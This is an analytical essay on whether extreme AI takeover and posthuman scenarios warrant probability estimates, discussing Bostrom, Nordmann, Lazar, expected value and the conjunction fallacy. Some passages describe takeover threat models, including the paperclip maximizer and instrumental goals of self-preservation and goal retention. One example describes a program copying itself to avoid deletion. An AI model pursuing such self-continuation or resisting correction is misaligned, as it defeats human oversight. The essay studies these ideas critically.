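# Extreme AI and posthuman scenarios: serious probabilities or a new Pascal's wager?

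## The charge against extreme scenarios and the ideas it uses

Extreme scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) describe a future in which AI or posthuman intelligence ends, replaces or permanently transforms humanity. Some writers think these scenarios should be assigned probabilities and considered in policy. Others answer that nobody has a testable basis for them, and that enormous stakes, "what if" questions, intuition and sympathy make them look more serious than they are. The dispute used to be limited to small expert circles and science fiction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the positions, say it is now at the forefront of public discourse.

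In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave a short version of the best-known scenario, an AI takeover that kills everyone. Programmers build a machine far more intelligent than themselves and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing everyone, including the person who asked the question, although nobody in the story wishes anyone harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a system that optimises for one goal could rationally pursue intermediate steps that are catastrophic for people.

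Bostrom's paper also describes a future run by a posthuman mind. Engineers copy one person's mind from the brain into a computer, which makes it easier to speed up and improve. Past a certain point the copy can redesign itself, and each cleverer version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one mind reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else stays roughly where they were. It may then prevent others from following, so that the world reflects a single egoist's preferences from then on. Bostrom counts this as a disaster even if humans survive.

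### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. A posthuman is a biological or artificial successor to present humans, with capacities far beyond theirs. Bostrom uses the word a little more narrowly, for the highly enhanced beings that humans might become.

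In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because of the second half of that definition, he also counts it as an existential disaster if people survive but never become posthuman, an outcome he calls "technological arrest". Someone who would be content with that outcome disagrees with him about values, and estimates of probability can't settle that disagreement.

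Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that if enhanced descendants or artificial minds replaced *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors were also intelligent and sentient. A posthuman future is therefore not bad by definition, and two people who quote a "probability of existential catastrophe" may be counting different futures as catastrophes.

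### Frequency, credence and expected value

Probability can mean how often something happens in a long run of cases, which is its frequency. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across collides with Earth about once every 500,000 years. That rate gives a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. The chance of extinction by impact must be lower, since he thinks a body would probably need to be 3 to 10 km across to wipe out humanity.

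Nobody can count past AI takeovers in this way, so a probability for a future one has to be a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Bostrom gave a credence when he said that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes combined below 25%.

A case from the 1940s shows the difference. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because what the people who ran it knew gave them reason for some credence in disaster. On this view, it can be reasonable to give some credence to an outcome that is in fact impossible, and later discovering that it is impossible does not show that anyone made a mistake. Defenders of extreme scenarios need this point because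 it lets them speak of risk before the facts are known. It also makes critics suspicious, because they want to know what evidence could count against such a probability.

Credences enter decisions through expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government compares two hazards. A flood has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000 people, which comes to 100 expected deaths. An exotic technology has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which comes to 8,000. By this measure, the technology is eighty times worse than the flood, although it will almost certainly never kill anyone. If the credence drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the expected deaths fall to 8 and the flood becomes the greater concern, yet few people have any feeling for the difference between those two credences.

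Greaves notes that the possible catastrophes are so large that reducing their probability "by even a tiny amount" could plausibly score very highly. The arithmetic is sound, but the ranking depends on the estimated reduction in probability, which is the hardest input to defend.

### The charge in premises

Critics seldom set out their case in full. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) locates most of the opposition in the popular media and finds hardly any scholarly work that develops it rigorously. Assembled from several critics, the charge runs as follows:

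1. Extreme scenarios enter the discussion as bare possibilities.
2. No testable procedure moves them from possible to probable.
3. Their seriousness comes from the stakes, the "what if" form, intuition and sympathy.
4. So they should not receive serious probability assessment.

Bostrom's text gives some support to premise 1. On whether an all-out nuclear war would exterminate humanity, he writes that for an existential risk "it suffices that we can't be sure that it wouldn't". He also gives an eleven-step account of how competition among fast-copying minds could eliminate the activities people value, which he describes as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof. But he leaves out supernovae, supervolcanoes and religious doomsday as too unlikely, and he gives an extremely small probability to a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, a common story in the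 mass media. He therefore does sort the possibilities, but it is an open question whether he has a firmer basis for this than judgment.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and an optimist about AI, says that nobody does. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument step by step: claims without testable hypotheses, predictive models or falsifiability are religious speculation; extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof; the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and has none; therefore it is unfounded. (He adds that the story contradicts itself, since it needs a machine clever enough to destroy the world and dim enough to follow a rule blindly. That objection concerns consistency, and it would stand or fall whatever one thought about testing.)

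Premise 2 also has support from writers who are not sceptics. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which takes no position on whether the danger is real, says that even indirect ways of getting empirical evidence typically require someone to build powerful AI. Gathering evidence this way would therefore increase the risk, if it exists.

The critics want extreme AI scenarios to be checked against evidence, as has been done in particle physics. Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* recalls the 2008 lawsuit against CERN, the European physics laboratory, by opponents who feared that its new collider would create a black hole. That scenario also began as a bare possibility, but physicists could check it against cosmic rays. Bostrom had already pointed out, about accelerators in general, that cosmic rays naturally collide at far higher energies than these machines reach. He found this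 reassuring but not conclusive, since some factor other than energy might matter. There are no naturally occurring superintelligences that would allow a similar check on AI scenarios.

Several critics support premise 3. According to *Against nanoethics*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that early ethical debate lends credence to futures whose likelihood nobody has rigorously tested. In the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) complain of a "rhetoric of probability" without calculation. Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), compares the appeal of high stakes to Pascal's wager, the argument that any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss.

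If all of this were true, it would explain why people find the scenarios gripping and give good reason to recheck their estimates. It would not show that the estimates are wrong, because a person can arrive at a sound figure for poor reasons. The charge therefore depends mainly on premise 2 and on the unstated assumption, needed to reach the conclusion, that a claim nobody can test deserves no probability.

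That step is open to doubt. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He had no testable procedure for arriving at that figure, yet it would be odd to say he should not have formed a view. A critic can fairly reply that Kennedy was judging weapons and adversaries that existed, whereas an AI takeover requires a machine that nobody has yet built. But a critic who makes this reply accepts that an untested probability may be legitimate, and is now questioning how much existing knowledge supports it.

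### Four complaints that critics run together

The charge sounds like one objection partly because its critics use words such as "speculative" for several different faults. At least four of them need separate answers:

- The probability is tiny. This is Fuller's starting point when he describes existential risk as the prospect of a very unlikely event.
- The probability is ungrounded. Whatever its size, nobody can show where the number came from. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this complaint when it holds that existential-risk claims "lack empirical warrant" and ranks them below observable harms such as job losses and bias.
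- The claim is untestable. No observation that anyone could make in time would count for or against it.
- The presentation misleads. The wording, the imagery or the choice of topic gives people a false impression, even if each statement is defensible.

The complaint that the probability is tiny applies to asteroid impact, but the other three complaints do not. The chance of being hit by a body large enough to matter is no more than about 1 in 5,000 per century. That figure is well grounded because it rests on an estimated collision rate, and it is testable because astronomers can catalogue the objects whose paths come near Earth and check whether any is on course to hit. Stating the rate plainly also misleads nobody. The small chance of an impact is therefore no reason to call the subject unscientific.

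A probability estimate can also be fairly large and have very little support. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question taken from a survey of AI experts. The typical answer was about 10%. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it widened the models' stated uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk.

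Ten per cent is far too high to dismiss as a one-in-a-million fantasy, but it is reasonable to complain that the figure is ungrounded. The opinions of language models depend on how developers trained them, so the figure may well reflect what people had already written on the subject. Agreement among 241 models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent observers would be.

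Criticism of how extreme AI scenarios are presented can be valid however probable the scenarios are. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes stories of AI doom as "sociotechnical fictions" that overshadow current and urgent problems and help to justify leaving control over AGI in the hands of a few. It argues that such talk creates an illusion of urgency whether or not AGI is technically feasible. This criticism could therefore be correct even if the danger were real and large, just as an alarmist headline can exaggerate a genuine epidemic. Likewise, proving that the stories serve somebody's interests does not make the scenarios less probable.

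Each complaint also needs a different answer. If critics say a probability is tiny, defenders need to argue for a larger one. If critics say the estimate is ungrounded, defenders need to show how it was derived, and if they say it is untestable, defenders need to name an observation that would change it. If the complaint is misleading presentation, defenders only need to describe the estimate more carefully. Debates go wrong when, for example, one side asks how anyone could know the probability and the other cites a survey average, which only addresses how large it is.

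### Three senses of "taking seriously"

People who agree that a scenario should be "taken seriously" may mean very different things. They may mean that someone should investigate it, assign it a probability, or act on it even when that requires real sacrifices.

Investigation is usually the least demanding response to an extreme scenario. Bostrom asked for more research in 2002 on the grounds that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Even some sceptics accept a version of this. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who regards "scoping out possibilities" as fine but thinks it futile to propose specific safety mechanisms for AGI before anyone understands what AGI would be. He likens that to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. But if researchers can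 study a dangerous system only by building one, the research already carries some of the risks of action.

Assigning a number is a separate step, and some people who are worried about AI refuse to take it. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) considers the risk significant enough to take "very seriously" but calls the phrase "probability of doom" badly misleading, because what happens depends on choices people have yet to make. He had grown frustrated with hearing employees of AI companies quote the figure fatalistically, as though their own decisions did not affect it. He also finds the current arguments on both sides weak. The charge as stated above does not apply to his position, because the conclusion in line 4 rules out probability assessment and he offers none.

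Action that requires sacrifices is the hardest to justify. It requires some estimate of both the baseline risk (the probability that the catastrophe happens if nothing more is done) and the marginal effect (how much a particular action would change that probability). A government that believes the baseline risk is 10% still does not know whether a given law would lower it to 9% or leave it unchanged.

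Bostrom even defends preemptive force against a sovereign state. In his example, the state insists on developing a form of nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere and refuses all regulation. He would allow force only if failure to act would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability". Elsewhere in the same paper, he writes that even a risk of about 1% would merit "very serious attention" because so much is at stake. That is a modest claim when used to argue for funding research, but a 1% risk would not meet his own condition for a military strike.

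## The "what if" form of argument

Premise 3 of the charge is that the scenarios owe part of their appeal to their "what if" form. The most developed version of this complaint, Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), is older than the current debate about AI. It criticised ethicists who discussed nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some of them were asking whether people would have a right to technologies that might make them immortal, or how the law should protect privacy once machines could read minds. Nordmann thought that both the enthusiasts and their opponents were wrong to treat a technology that nobody had as if it were on its way.

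### How the "if" disappears

The mistake starts from a sentence that may be perfectly true. Nordmann grants that if people were ever able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. That sentence gives no information about whether anyone will conquer ageing. He objects to what it turns into, which is that anyone who now doubts the research is complicit in murder. The condition has dropped out, and an accusation against people alive today has taken its place. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening" the conditional. It usually runs like this:

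1. Someone describes a technology that is at best theoretically possible.
2. They work out what would follow if it existed, and the result is alarming or wonderful.
3. The discussion turns to that result, for example to who would be liable or who would have rights.
4. They conclude that society must act now, or it will be unprepared when the technology arrives.

Between the "if" in step 1 and the "when" in step 4, nobody has given a reason to think the technology is coming. One of Nordmann's examples from 2007 is that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, legislators need to change the criminal code so that courts can hold machines responsible.

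Sometimes a trend line seems to supply the missing reason. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which allow paralysed patients to spell out words on a screen. In 2002 the patients could transmit 2 bits per minute, and four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that the growth would continue. He also doubted that it would lead to transmitting thoughts. The patients were operating a device by concentrating, whereas a thought has meaning, and he saw no clear progress in finding meanings in the brain. The same doubt applies to AI, where a rising test score is evidence about a takeover only if the test measures abilities that a takeover would require.

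For contrast, Nordmann offers a conditional about the climate: if present warming trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades. This has the same form and a frightening consequence. People responded by asking whether they had reason to believe that the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Those questions are about the present and the past, where there is evidence, and the answers decide whether the "if" holds.

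Climate scientists could measure warming because it was already under way, and Nordmann points out that their forecast didn't depend on any scientific breakthrough. Nobody can measure a superintelligence that does not exist. But his advice still applies to AI, because researchers can examine how quickly present systems are improving and what might hold them back.

### Putting the "if" back

Take the sentence "if someone builds a superintelligence, humanity loses control of its future". Let B be the event that someone builds one this century, and L the loss of control that results. The probability that both happen is

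P(B and L) = P(B) × P(L | B)

where P(L | B) means the probability of the loss given that someone has built the machine. Suppose that a reader finds the arguments about control fairly convincing and puts P(L | B) at 0.5. The overall risk still depends on P(B), as these invented figures show:

| P(B): someone builds it | P(L given B): loss if they do | P(B and L): overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
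| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The foreshortened argument skips P(B), so a reader who goes straight from the arguments about control to "there is a 50% chance that we lose control" has set P(B) to 1 without noticing. This makes the risk look 50 times too large if P(B) should be 0.02, but only 1.25 times too large if it should be 0.8. Foreshortening is therefore a serious error about a remote technology and a small one about a technology that is almost certain to arrive. We can't apply Nordmann's verdict on immortality to AI until someone has estimated how remote the relevant kind of AI is.

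The sentence also hides an assumption in its second half. Read literally, "humanity loses control" sets P(L | B) to 1, and that needs an argument of its own. Anyone who goes on to say that governments must act also has to estimate the marginal effect of acting. A ban on development would work mainly by lowering P(B), while research into controlling AI would work by lowering P(L | B). Two people can agree on the overall risk and still disagree about which of these to support. (Estimates that multiply a longer chain of factors have further problems.)

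People who refuse to speculate can make the opposite mistake and plan as if P(B) were 0. Bostrom argued against this in a 2006 essay. He wrote that to assume AI is impossible or thousands of years away is "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and that it is therefore important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann singles out this essay and accuses Bostrom of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. He likens this to creationists' demand for equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

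Nordmann's accusation goes too far, because in the passage he quotes, Bostrom asks readers to consider a possibility and does not call the odds even. But Nordmann is right that being unable to rule something out doesn't give it a probability, since "we can't be sure it won't happen" is compatible with every row of the table.

### What nature permits and what people can build

According to Nordmann, people overestimate the "if" partly because they confuse two kinds of possibility. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if humans can build it. Promises about nanotechnology often moved from physical to technical possibility without any argument.

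He cites Alasdair Urquhart, who made a similar complaint about the philosophy of mind. A program that could pass for a human in conversation may exist as a mathematical object, but that doesn't mean anyone could build a device to run it. Running it takes computing resources, which people who argue from imaginary machines tend to ignore.

This example looks different after recent progress in AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought true competence in language would require AGI. General-purpose models that can produce almost any kind of text arrived soon afterwards. The distinction between physical and technical possibility still holds, but their arrival shows that people can also be too confident that something is out of reach.

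For superintelligence, the distinction divides P(B) into smaller questions. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can reproduce it in a machine, let alone greatly exceed it. Even if they can, somebody has to decide to do it. Nordmann complains that a newspaper headline about "no stop button" in the race to re-engineer humans made technology sound like a force of nature rather than the result of investment and choice.

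Schuster and Woods make a related criticism in *Calamity Theory*, arguing that existential-risk studies does not adequately theorise the difference between the unlikely and the impossible. A scenario that nature forbids has zero chance of happening, so no stakes can make it important, whereas one that is merely very difficult to bring about has a small but positive chance, so large stakes may count for something. If an analyst's probability only reflects not knowing which case applies, as with the first atomic test, the analyst should say so.

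### Nordmann's three complaints

Nordmann objects that ethics of this kind rests on credulity, wastes scarce ethical concern, and raises some questions that make no sense.

The complaint about credulity is that people who present themselves as tough-minded about the future often haven't checked whether the future they describe is plausible. One example given is a newspaper article that predicted routine brain implants within 30 years and assured readers that this was not far-fetched. It was written without consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers, and its evidence was that the predictions had provoked a fierce debate. Opponents can add to the problem, because a long book arguing against immortality also gives the impression that it is coming. Where the complaint is accurate, the remedy is to state the grounds for the "if", but the complaint doesn't show that no grounds exist.

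Nordmann's main example of wasted concern involves deep-brain stimulation. While ethicists were discussing machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using implanted electrodes to change patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. He thought this use of electrodes deserved the attention more. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the warning that ethical work on nanotechnology should not end up as "speculative ethics".

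Nordmann's most philosophical complaint, the one about sense, is that people cannot really imagine themselves as something other than what they are, so they have no standpoint from which to judge whether an enhanced humanity would be better. He sees no way to tell, for example, whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. People debating enhancement avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a list of functions, such as memory and running speed, and asking whether each could be improved.

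This is a problem for anyone who claims that a posthuman future would be an improvement, or who considers it a disaster if humanity never reaches one, as Bostrom does. It is much less of a problem for scenarios of takeover or extinction. People know what it means to die or to lose power over their own affairs, and they can object to either without imagining the inner life of a superintelligence.

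Nordmann accepts that improbable scenarios can be useful. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives us about everything we perceive, and philosophers have learned from the idea without believing in the demon. Similarly, people can use stories about enhanced humans to think about what they value, as long as they don't mistake the stories for forecasts.

He also says that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that the scenario is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. Ethicists can then question the vision behind that research, starting with how credible its claims are and whether the technology would solve an acknowledged problem. By this standard, superintelligence is a legitimate subject today, because some AI laboratories say they are trying to build it. Nordmann could still conclude that they will fail, but he could not object to the inquiry on the ground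 that nobody is working on the "if".

### The case for speculating anyway

Other ethicists replied to Nordmann with a cost-benefit argument. A severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. People insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down. On this view, asking whether a topic is speculative is a distraction, and ethicists should ask where their effort would do the most good, which will sometimes be on a current problem and sometimes on a remote one. A rule against speculation would also leave scientists without ethical guidance about the possible results of their work.

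The reply shows that ethicists need not discuss only what is likely. But it does not justify the foreshortened conditional, because the expected value of preparing still depends on P(B). Fire insurers know roughly how often houses burn, but if nobody knows P(B) to within a factor of a thousand, the value of preparing is at least as uncertain. And if the stakes can grow without limit, they can make preparing seem worthwhile at any probability above zero, which is where the comparison with Pascal's wager begins.

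Timing is also a problem. Brey (2012) notes that while a technology is still in research and development, ethicists cannot reliably know what issues it will raise in society. During basic research, people may not yet know what devices could result, so reflection on their consequences may be "wholly speculative". Ethicists would know more if they waited, but by then developers may have settled the design and companies may have invested heavily in it.

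Grunwald, whose book chapter builds on a 2010 paper, looks for a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, provided that those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge, if any, their assumptions rest on, and stop calling the result applied ethics. He classes it as "explorative philosophy", which examines what people mean by a vision of the future, what the vision reveals about how they see human beings, and how much anyone knows about it.

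*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing, argues that such exploration is useful. Speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise overlook, and it can let them reframe an issue or ask a question that nobody would have raised.

Grunwald's position works well for the mildest sense of "taking seriously", which is investigating a scenario. It offers little to a government deciding whether to restrict AI development, because exploring a takeover scenario can show that it is coherent but not how probable it is.

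### How far ahead can ethicists see?

Lazar's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute tries to make speculation useful for action by limiting how far it goes. He accepts some of the criticism, writing that much of the theory of existential risk from AI is explicitly deterministic because some of its proponents think they can predict human extinction without knowing anything about the world a superintelligence would arrive in.

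His limit is the "technological horizon", which covers the possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI systems and about present social, political and economic structures. If the AI is purely hypothetical, almost anything could happen, and nobody can influence its design. If society is hypothetical as well, there is nothing stable to reason from.

Inside the horizon, Lazar wants ethicists to ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained certain abilities, rather than predict how everything will turn out. His main example is the language model agent, a system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. He leaves open whether such agents will stall for years, match a competent computer user or surpass people in every respect. But if they work well and today's large platform companies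 deploy them, he expects them to concentrate power further. He keeps both conditions explicit, and his conclusion is about one hazard, which designers could try to reduce.

Lazar cites discrimination by algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and he credits them with keeping the harm below what their research had led people to fear. This is plausible for the cases he mentions, such as facial recognition, where developers improved systems after researchers exposed the faults. It is weaker as general proof, because the harm would also have been smaller than expected if the fears had been exaggerated.

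It is harder to say whether extreme scenarios fall inside the horizon. Lazar considers "transformative AI", which would rapidly and radically change more or less every sector of society and have abilities that are difficult to anticipate. He suspects that it falls inside, because he sees a non-trivial prospect of such AI within a decade and thinks it would probably resemble existing systems and come from the companies that lead the field now. He concedes that experts reasonably disagree, and that the answer depends on what they expect. Someone who expects transformative AI to be quite unlike present systems, or the world to be very different by the time it appears, should consider the exercise neither feasible nor urgent.

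This is a better test than asking whether a scenario sounds like science fiction, but it has two difficulties. First, the method depends on holding society roughly fixed, and transformative AI would by definition change almost all of it. Lazar acknowledges this, and thinks ethicists would have to trace how society might reach the end state instead of simply imagining it. Second, "non-trivial prospect" is itself an estimate of something like P(B). Lazar supports it with recent progress and the remark that even well-known sceptics expect human-level AI within a decade or two. A takeover by superintelligence is less likely than transformative AI, because it also requires several more things to go wrong.

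Lazar and Nordmann also disagree about how readers treat conditional projections. Lazar says that these projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype", since they describe only what would follow if certain abilities appeared. That is logically correct, but Nordmann's complaint is that people start with a correct conditional and then forget the condition. Careful wording by the original author may not prevent this.

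### The critique reaches AI

By 2023 politicians were repeating statements about extinction from AI. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, echoed one in a speech to the European Parliament that September. They also quote a description of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor rejected, as dealing with "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They apply Nordmann's phrase about foreshortening to this kind of talk.

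The phrase does not fit every law about future systems. A legislature can write the "if" into the law, so that a duty begins only when a developer trains a model with specified abilities. Being wrong about P(B) then does fairly little harm, since the duty never takes effect if no such model appears. A general halt to development, by contrast, burdens people whether or not the dangerous model was ever possible.

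To find out how scholars support their claims, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They found 233 publications and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a common coding sheet. They looked at how the authors defined AI and risk, how they handled time and probability, and which material and social conditions they discussed.

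They found that many papers define AI by comparison with humans, and that a considerable proportion refer to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Authors tended to assume that machines would acquire such properties, without showing how. When they did so, they often switched from AI to AGI, a term that remained poorly defined. This is foreshortening within a single paper, because evidence about existing systems is used to draw conclusions about a machine that nobody has built.

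Many authors calculated probabilities and thresholds. One put a 5% probability on AGI within a few years and assumed that it would pose an existential risk as soon as it existed. The reviewers argue that such figures seem objective, and that claiming to reduce a risk by some percentage implies that people should act.

Their most striking result is that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, access to chips and data, or international politics. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that limits on resources and the laws of physics would slow the growth of AI capabilities. Estimating P(B) in the earlier formula requires evidence about these conditions, so the finding supports Nordmann's diagnosis fairly directly.

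Bareis and colleagues describe how common each pattern is with words such as "many" and "widespread", which makes it hard to judge how typical their examples are. They searched for peer-reviewed work in English, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They acknowledge that many critics seem to publish outside the two databases they used, and some of the better arguments on the other side may also have appeared elsewhere.

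They conclude that AI existential risks are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that 81 papers argue badly for P(B) because they neglect the conditions for building advanced AI, but it doesn't show that P(B) is low. Taking those conditions into account could lower the estimate, if chips are in short supply, or raise it, if investment surges.

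*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) is more hostile. Grba, an artist and researcher, traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and commercial interest. He connects the "what if" form to what science fiction critics call the novum, an invented but scientifically explainable novelty that sets a story going. A novum only has to be imaginable within its story, and Grba objects to using it as a basis for predictions.

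He presents two main obstacles to any forecast of AGI or superintelligence. There is no precise definition of intelligence for measuring how close a machine has come, and there are no precedents for calibrating a prediction because such a breakthrough would happen only once. He thinks that, because of these obstacles, most speculation about AI has no legitimate role in policy.

The lack of precedents makes it hard to give a precise figure. Not having a definition of intelligence matters less than Grba suggests, because people can describe a hazard by what a system does. A program that breaks into hospital computers and copies itself to avoid deletion would be dangerous whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent.

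Grba also says that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world but never how it would come to exist, which would make Bostrom a clear example of skipping P(B). But the book's subtitle is *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and Grba himself says it speculates about the pathways to such a machine, so his objection must be that the pathways are unconvincing. Much of the rest of his paper is about the funding, politics and personal conduct of people in the field, which doesn't change either factor in the formula.

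### Does speculation crowd out present harms?

Many critics of extreme scenarios share Nordmann's concern about wasted attention. Bareis and colleagues argue that attention is limited, so resources spent on one future must come from another future or from a present problem. Grba, drawing partly on Schuster and Woods, adds that people who study existential risk pay little attention to marginalised groups and colonised societies, who are already in danger.

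Lazar rejects the argument entirely. He says that nobody can settle in advance whether campaigning on one issue takes support away from another or adds to it, because this is an empirical matter. He adds that future harms might be morally more serious than current ones, in which case diverting some support to them would be justified.

Whether concern about extreme AI scenarios diverts resources from present harms probably depends on the resource. A research council with a fixed budget that funds a project on AI takeover cannot spend the same money on a study of biased hiring software. Public concern may not be fixed in the same way. Someone who reads about extinction may become less worried about bias, or may become more suspicious of AI in general and worry about both. Researchers can test this by showing extinction headlines to one randomly chosen group and neutral headlines to another,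 then asking both groups about present harms. If the first group is less concerned about those harms, that is evidence of diversion.

Critics' examples don't include this comparison. Von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047 show that extreme scenarios reached politics, but not which other measures would have received the attention instead. Lazar's example of discriminatory algorithms complicates the picture, because bias is now a standard example of a present harm, but the researchers who first raised it were partly anticipating future harm.

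## Intuition, vivid stories and sympathy

Premise 3 of the charge says that people take extreme scenarios seriously partly because of intuition and sympathy. Much of the intuition comes from thought experiments, short imaginary cases that philosophers use to test a general claim. The best known in this debate is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paperclips.

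### What the paperclip maximizer shows

The paperclip example appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He writes that it seems "perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose only goal is arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, leading the machine to turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom says that this "could result", but he doesn't estimate how likely the mistake is.

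Many people's first reaction is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to want anything so silly. That assumes great intelligence always brings sensible goals, and a single coherent counterexample, however contrived, is enough to refute that assumption.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point into the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who plans his life with normal care except that he never minds what he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers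 this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

A footnote limits the thesis to what is logically possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are also physically possible. Neither claim shows how likely such a machine is. A skilled surgeon could hate his patients, so medical skill doesn't guarantee goodwill. But estimating how many surgeons are dangerous requires looking at how hospitals select and supervise them. For AI, it requires looking at how developers give their systems goals and how often they get it wrong.

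Bostrom does offer further premises about likelihood. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping their final goals unchanged. A reader can accept the orthogonality thesis and reject both claims. Bostrom himself lists exceptions to the second, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that even the stable, overwhelming goals in his argument are ones a superintelligence "could be" programmed to have.

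In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk against Bostrom's book of the same name, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacks the paperclip example. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and that a paperclip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips. That may be a good forecast, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which only concerns what minds are possible. He also suggests that complex motives may be part of what it means to be intelligent. If so, the thesis is false as worded, but a machine that planned superbly for a trivial end would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

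### Why detail makes a story convincing

A thought experiment can make its outcome feel probable, especially when the story is vivid. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied one way this happens. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

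Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Yet Yudkowsky, a leading defender of extreme AI scenarios, reports in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) that 89% of 88 students ranked the feminist bank teller statement as more probable. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and training did not remove it. Tversky and Kahneman tested novices, students who had taken statistics courses, and doctoral students in decision science, using Linda and a similar character called Bill. The combined statement ranked above its less likely part in all 12 comparisons. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) note that 85% still picked the wrong statement when they had only the two about Linda to choose from.

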